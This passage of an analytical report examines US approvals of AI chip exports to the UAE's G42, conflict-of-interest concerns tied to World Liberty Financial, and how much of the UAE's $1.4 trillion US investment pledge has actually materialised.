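The administration argued that refusing to sell chips would push Gulf countries towards Chinese suppliers. Sacks said Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East". *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, called the policy a gamble that the revenue and innovation from competing with Chinese firms would outweigh the increased risk of chips being diverted.

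Huawei looked like a weak competitor in the UAE in 2025. It had offered customers a few thousand older chips, plus remote access to better systems in China, and had made little progress by July. This undermines the claim that the UAE would otherwise have built its data centres with Chinese chips, at least in the short term, but not the administration's other argument, that the sales would bring investment to the United States.

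Smuggling is probably easier to prevent at a few large sites with American operators than among many small buyers. Remote access is harder to control. Just Security objected that the July rule had removed limits on Chinese use of Emirati data centres, because those limits were conditions of licences that G42 no longer needed. It also warned that the US government would be less able to protect advanced AI models in the UAE from theft.

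BIS has since closed at least part of the gap. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies require a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies on the UAE's approved list still face restrictions on how customers use the chips, so the new requirement probably applies to them too. The rule's effect will depend on what counts as significant and whether BIS can find out who is using the chips.

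G42 is testing a monitoring system that tracks the work running on the company's chips and is meant to let American officials check in real time that no unauthorised customers are using them. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the system at a congressional hearing in February 2026 but described it as voluntary. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties with China.

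### World Liberty Financial

Critics have also objected to the chip approvals as a conflict of interest, because G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, has financial ties to Trump's family. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for about $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report based largely on press investigations, lists reported upfront payments of at least $187 million to Trump family entities and $31 million to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. G42's chief executive and its general counsel joined World Liberty's board.

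In a second deal, announced in May 2025, MGX used World Liberty's digital currency, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. USD1 is a stablecoin, designed to be worth one dollar, and World Liberty can earn interest on the dollars that back it. Bloomberg estimated that a 4% return on $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, including about $30 million for the Trump family.

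The Senate Democrats listed ten policy decisions, including the chip approvals, that benefited the UAE after the first deal, and said these decisions raised the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify after BIS promised in July 2026 to favour MGX's licence applications, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

At the February hearing, Helberg rejected the suggestion of a link. He said the United States wants to export AI chips, so the suggestion wrongly assumed that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had. The Next Web noted that no one had made a finding of improper conduct against any of the parties.

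The order of events does not show that the payments influenced the decisions. Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same chip allowance as G42 in November 2025, which supports Helberg's argument that the administration wanted to sell chips across the Gulf. The July 2026 rule is harder to explain this way because it treated the UAE better than Saudi Arabia or Israel. Emirati support in the Iran war is another possible reason for this.

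But a conflict of interest doesn't require proof of a bribe. Trump's officials are deciding how many chips G42 can buy while its chairman has business ties to Trump's family, and they must decide again by 6 April 2027.

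## How much of the money has arrived?

There is no public total for what the UAE has invested under the framework. If the $1.4 trillion arrived at an even pace, about $240 billion would have reached the United States by early December 2026. Between March 2025 and June 2026, deals in which an Emirati investor appears to have committed the whole published sum came to only about $19 billion, and the investors may not have paid all of that yet. Stakes in AI companies bought at undisclosed prices could add a good deal to that, as could unreported purchases of shares and bonds.

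The UAE never promised to invest at an even pace, and spending on large projects tends to start slowly because designing a smelter, for example, costs much less than building it. Emirati officials say they are ahead of schedule, but that claim depends heavily on what they count.

### The official claims

Khaldoon Al Mubarak said in the UAE Embassy's June 2026 announcement, "We are exceeding commitments we made to the US one year ago." Neither government appears to have published the first-year targets or the progress report behind that claim.

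On 19 October, Al Otaiba told the US-UAE Business Council in a letter that Emirati spending and investment in American technology, businesses and energy projects came to hundreds of billions of dollars. According to EconoTimes, the letter listed projects and sums but did not show how they added up to that total. At an even pace, the UAE would have invested about $220 billion by then, so the claimed total would put it roughly on schedule if it covered only investment. The word "spending" suggests that it also includes purchases.

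Some of the listed money also depends on later steps. The ambassador cited Equatys, a satellite company that the Emirati firm Space42 and the American firm Viasat agreed in September to set up. Together, the two firms could contribute up to $1 billion, but only after they form the company and meet the deal's closing conditions.

Other official totals have included money flowing in both directions. In February 2026 the UAE Embassy counted 39 major deals "between UAE and US companies" in 2025, worth hundreds of billions of dollars (UAE Embassy's *UAE Remains Top US Export Market in Middle East*). On its AI partnership page, the embassy puts Emirati investment in AI at hundreds of billions "in both countries", which would include the Abu Dhabi campus.

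The Circuit's news report *UAE expands U.S. investments amid disruptions from Iran war* (2026) describes the $1.4 trillion as "planned and existing investments", which makes it unclear how much of the pledge is new. If "existing" meant the $1 trillion that the UAE says it already had in the United States, only $400 billion would be new. That reading conflicts with the White House's original announcement, so "existing" more likely refers to deals made since the pledge.

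The few specific figures suggest a slower pace. In the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Commercial Attaché Discusses A:5 Designation, Pax Silica, and Expanding U.S.-U.A.E. Investment*, the attaché said the embassy had tracked more than 13 new deals between the two countries, worth over $10 billion, since the Iran war began in late February 2026. Spread evenly, the framework would need almost $12 billion a month. The attaché nevertheless said it was ahead of schedule.

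Energy is the only sector where progress can be compared with a public target. Emirati energy investments were $70 billion in May 2025, and the UAE promised to increase them by $370 billion over ten years. A year later, the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council put them at $85 billion. If the $70 billion and $85 billion figures use the same measure, the UAE achieved 4% of the promised increase in the first 10% of the time. Some of the $15 billion increase may be debt or higher valuations, because the original figures were for enterprise value.

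### The Business Council's $100 billion

The most detailed public evidence for progress is the list that the council published in May 2026, a year after Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. It counted "more than $100 billion in investments, purchases, and deals" but did not show which items make up the total. These are the listed items with a stated value, sorted by where the money goes:

| Type of item | Examples | Total |
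|---|---|---|
| Emirati aircraft orders | Emirates $38 billion, Etihad $14.5 billion, Flydubai $13 billion | $65.5 billion |
| Arms sales to the UAE | Missile defence, counter-drone systems, missiles and munitions | $8.6 billion |
| American money going to the UAE | Oil and gas projects $60 billion, Microsoft $15.2 billion | $75.5 billion |
| Deals in which Emirati funds were among several investors | Aligned Data Centers $40 billion, Waymo $16 billion, Crusoe $1.4 billion | $57.4 billion |
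| Other Emirati investments and joint ventures | Oklahoma smelter $4 billion, Traverse Midstream $2.25 billion | $8.1 billion |

The table leaves out Borouge International, a plastics company worth $60 billion that XRG and the Austrian firm OMV created. It has American plants, but it is a global business based in Vienna.

Even without Borouge, the items add up to about $215 billion, so the council presumably left some out or counted only part of their value. The three aircraft orders and the full price of Aligned alone would exceed $100 billion. If the council counted only those, almost two-thirds of the total would be aircraft purchases, and much of the rest would come from MGX's partners.

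The arms sales are less certain than the aircraft orders. The council lists sales that the US government has approved, but their values are estimates and the UAE does not have to buy. Microsoft's $15.2 billion covers 2023 to 2029, so the company had spent some of it before the pledge.

Semafor's *UAE delivers on US investment pledge* (2026) correctly describes the $100 billion as "investment and trade deals". The list of deals is good evidence that business between the two countries is growing, but most of its stated value is not Emirati investment in the United States.

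### The embassy's list of deals

The embassy also lists individual deals in UAE Preferred's *An Investment Partnership Accelerating Every Year*. The entries with a stated value from March 2025 to June 2026 add up to about $182 billion. This includes the Etihad order, which the embassy dates to January 2025 but the White House announced in May. An even pace would have required about $175 billion by mid-June, so by this count the UAE would be slightly ahead of schedule. The embassy has not said whether its progress report counted deals this way.

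The $182 billion consists of three very different kinds of entry:

- **Boeing orders:** $65.5 billion.
- **Projects and deals entered at full value**, although others provide some or most of the money: $97.7 billion.
- **Deals in which the Emirati investor appears to have committed the whole sum:** $18.9 billion.

The full value of the largest projects can be far greater than the Emirati contribution. The embassy lists Frontier, a campus that the American company Vantage Data Centers is building in Texas, at $25 billion. The only Emirati money in Vantage that it mentions is ADIA's share of a $1.6 billion investment with GIC, a Singaporean state fund. That investment was for Vantage's expansion in Asia and the Pacific, including a campus in Malaysia.

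Another entry is $21.5 billion for Commonwealth LNG, a gas export plant in Louisiana. Mubadala's energy company owns 24.1% of Caturus, the American group developing the plant. Its proportional share of the cost would be about $5.2 billion, or less if the developers borrow part of the money.

The embassy also lists the $16 billion that GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker mostly owned by Mubadala, announced in June 2025 for its factories in New York and Vermont. GlobalFoundries can pay for this work from its own revenue, loans and American subsidies, so Mubadala is not necessarily sending $16 billion. A February 2024 entry lists $11.6 billion for the company's New York site, and the two plans may overlap.

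More than half of the $18.9 billion is a $10 billion commitment by Mubadala to TWG Global, an American holding company with interests in sports and entertainment. The commitment was part of a $12.5 billion "two-way deal", so some money apparently went in the other direction. The $18.9 billion also includes MGX's $2 billion investment in Binance, which the embassy lists under the exchange's American affiliate, Binance.US.

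However, the list also omits a lot of Emirati money. It gives no value for MGX's share of Aligned or its stakes in Anthropic and xAI, because the investors have not disclosed these sums. It also excludes routine share and bond purchases by funds like ADIA. The $18.9 billion could therefore overstate the money paid or understate the total invested.

Purchases may also account for many of the "hundreds of thousands of jobs" that the embassy says Emirati investment is supporting. The embassy credits Etihad's order alone with up to 60,000 jobs, compared with 1,000 direct jobs at the planned smelter.

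### What US statistics show

Official American data show no increase in Emirati direct investment. The UAE's stock of direct investment in the United States fell from $36.3 billion in 2023 to $35.3 billion in 2024 and $33.8 billion in 2025, the year of the pledge.

The total stock of foreign direct investment in the United States rose by $266 billion in 2025 to $5.86 trillion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Direct Investment by Country and Industry, 2025* (2026). The UAE's share was about 0.6%.

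The figures are a poor test of the whole pledge, partly because they stop at the end of 2025, nine months after the announcement, and count only money that has moved. A deal that investors signed in October 2025 but paid for in 2026 would not appear. The bureau will not publish country figures for 2026 until July 2027.

They also leave out some of the UAE's most prominent investments. MGX helped lead a $30 billion funding round in February 2026 for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models. The round valued the company at $380 billion, so the round's investors together received about 8% of it, less than the 10% stake that FDI requires.

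Investments through private equity funds can be missing from the statistics too, because investors in such a fund usually have no vote in the companies it buys. The statistics also exclude money that an Emirati-backed project borrows from American banks.

The bureau's country figures also leave out most price gains because they use historical cost, which is roughly what investors originally paid. If an Emirati fund's 20% stake in a power company doubles in value, the FDI stock barely changes unless the company reinvests profits.

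None of this explains why the Bureau of Industry and Security put Emirati "foreign direct investment" at over $1 trillion in its July 2026 rule on chip exports. Both bureaus belong to the Commerce Department, yet their figures differ by a factor of about 30. A true FDI stock of $1 trillion would put the UAE ahead of Japan, the largest direct investor by ultimate owner, which had $827 billion at the end of 2025.

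The figure for Japan counts investments by the final owner's country, and no country exceeds it on that basis. This includes investments made through companies in the Netherlands or Luxembourg, which can otherwise hide the investor's nationality. The export-control bureau most likely repeated the embassy's broader total and called it FDI.

UAE USA United put the UAE's holdings before the pledge at $1 trillion, and 吳 (2026), in *阿拉伯聯合大公國對美投資達1兆美元 聚焦AI與基礎建設*, reported the same figure for cumulative investment in November 2026. If hundreds of billions of dollars in new investment had arrived since the pledge, the total should have risen noticeably. But $1 trillion may be a round number that nobody has updated.

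Global SWF, a research firm that tracks state-owned investors, put the 2025 spending of the seven largest Gulf state funds at $119 billion worldwide. That is less than the pledge's yearly average of $140 billion, and it includes funds from other Gulf countries. The Emirati funds must therefore have spent even less in the United States. But the pledge can also draw on state companies, private firms and borrowing, which this figure would not fully capture.

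### From announcement to payment

An investment can appear in the news at least three times: when the investor announces a plan, when it signs a contract, and when it pays, usually as the deal closes after regulators have approved it. For example, Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company agreed through a subsidiary to buy Traverse Midstream, an Oklahoma company with stakes in gas pipelines, for $2.25 billion. In May 2026 the Business Council listed this among "key transactions", which suggests the purchase was complete, but also wrote that the subsidiary "is acquiring" the company.

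The five projects that the White House named in March 2025 have reached different stages:

| Project | Value of the whole project | Emirati part | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Infrastructure Partnership | Up to $100 billion | MGX's share undisclosed | First major deal: Aligned Data Centers, for $40 billion |
| ADQ and Energy Capital Partners | $25 billion | Half of the partnership | The embassy lists no later purchase or power plant |
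| XRG and NextDecade | No total in the announcement | 11.7% of the gas plant's first phase, at an undisclosed price | Purchase completed |
| ADQ and Orion | $1.2 billion | ADQ's share undisclosed | Joined a $1.8 billion minerals consortium |
| Emirates Global Aluminium's smelter | $4 billion | Joint venture with Century Aluminum | "Advancing plans" in June 2026 |

XRG's purchase is the clearest example of a completed investment, but the deal predates the pledge. The minerals consortium includes the U.S. International Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency. It aims to secure minerals for American supply chains, which it could do without opening mines in the United States.

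Some descriptions of the smelter overstate its progress. In its list of deals, the embassy writes that Emirates Global Aluminium "invested $4 billion". The Business Council wrote in May 2026 that the company "is building" the plant, but a month later the embassy wrote only that it was "advancing plans". The project now has an American partner, Century Aluminum, and a planned site in Inola, Oklahoma, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's money man pledges accelerated US investment*. Because it has a partner, the Emirati company will probably pay less than the full $4 billion.

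### The AI deals

The purchase of Aligned, a data-centre company, is the largest result so far from the five projects. In October 2025 MGX joined BlackRock's infrastructure business, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI in agreeing to buy Aligned from funds run by Macquarie, an Australian financial group. Aligned has more than 50 campuses in North and South America, with 5 gigawatts of capacity. By June 2026 Semafor was describing the purchase as complete.

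The deal valued Aligned at $40 billion, and that money mostly pays for an existing business. The buyers' money goes to the previous owners, who can invest it anywhere. The deal will add to America's computing capacity only if the new owners build more than the old ones would have.

Altera, which makes programmable chips, is a similar case. MGX and the American investment firm Silver Lake bought 51% of it from Intel in September 2025, and Intel kept the rest. The money went to Intel, an American chipmaker that could use it for its own factories, but the amount MGX paid is undisclosed.

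In October 2025 Mubadala's asset-management business and the American firm Valor Equity Partners led a $1.4 billion funding round for Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's first large American data centre. Mubadala must have contributed only part of that sum, but a funding round brings new money into the company itself, so Crusoe can spend it directly on construction.

The rounds for AI developers are much larger. MGX took part in xAI's $20 billion round in January 2026 and in two Anthropic rounds, one of $30 billion in February and one of $65 billion by June. It also helped lead a $1 billion round for the data company Databricks, and Mubadala joined a $16 billion round for the self-driving car company Waymo.

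Together with Crusoe's, these six rounds raised about $133 billion, nearly as much as the pledge would average in a year. Most of that money came from non-Emirati investors. UAE Preferred lists the Emirati share of each round as undisclosed. If Emirati funds provided a tenth of the total, they contributed about $13 billion.
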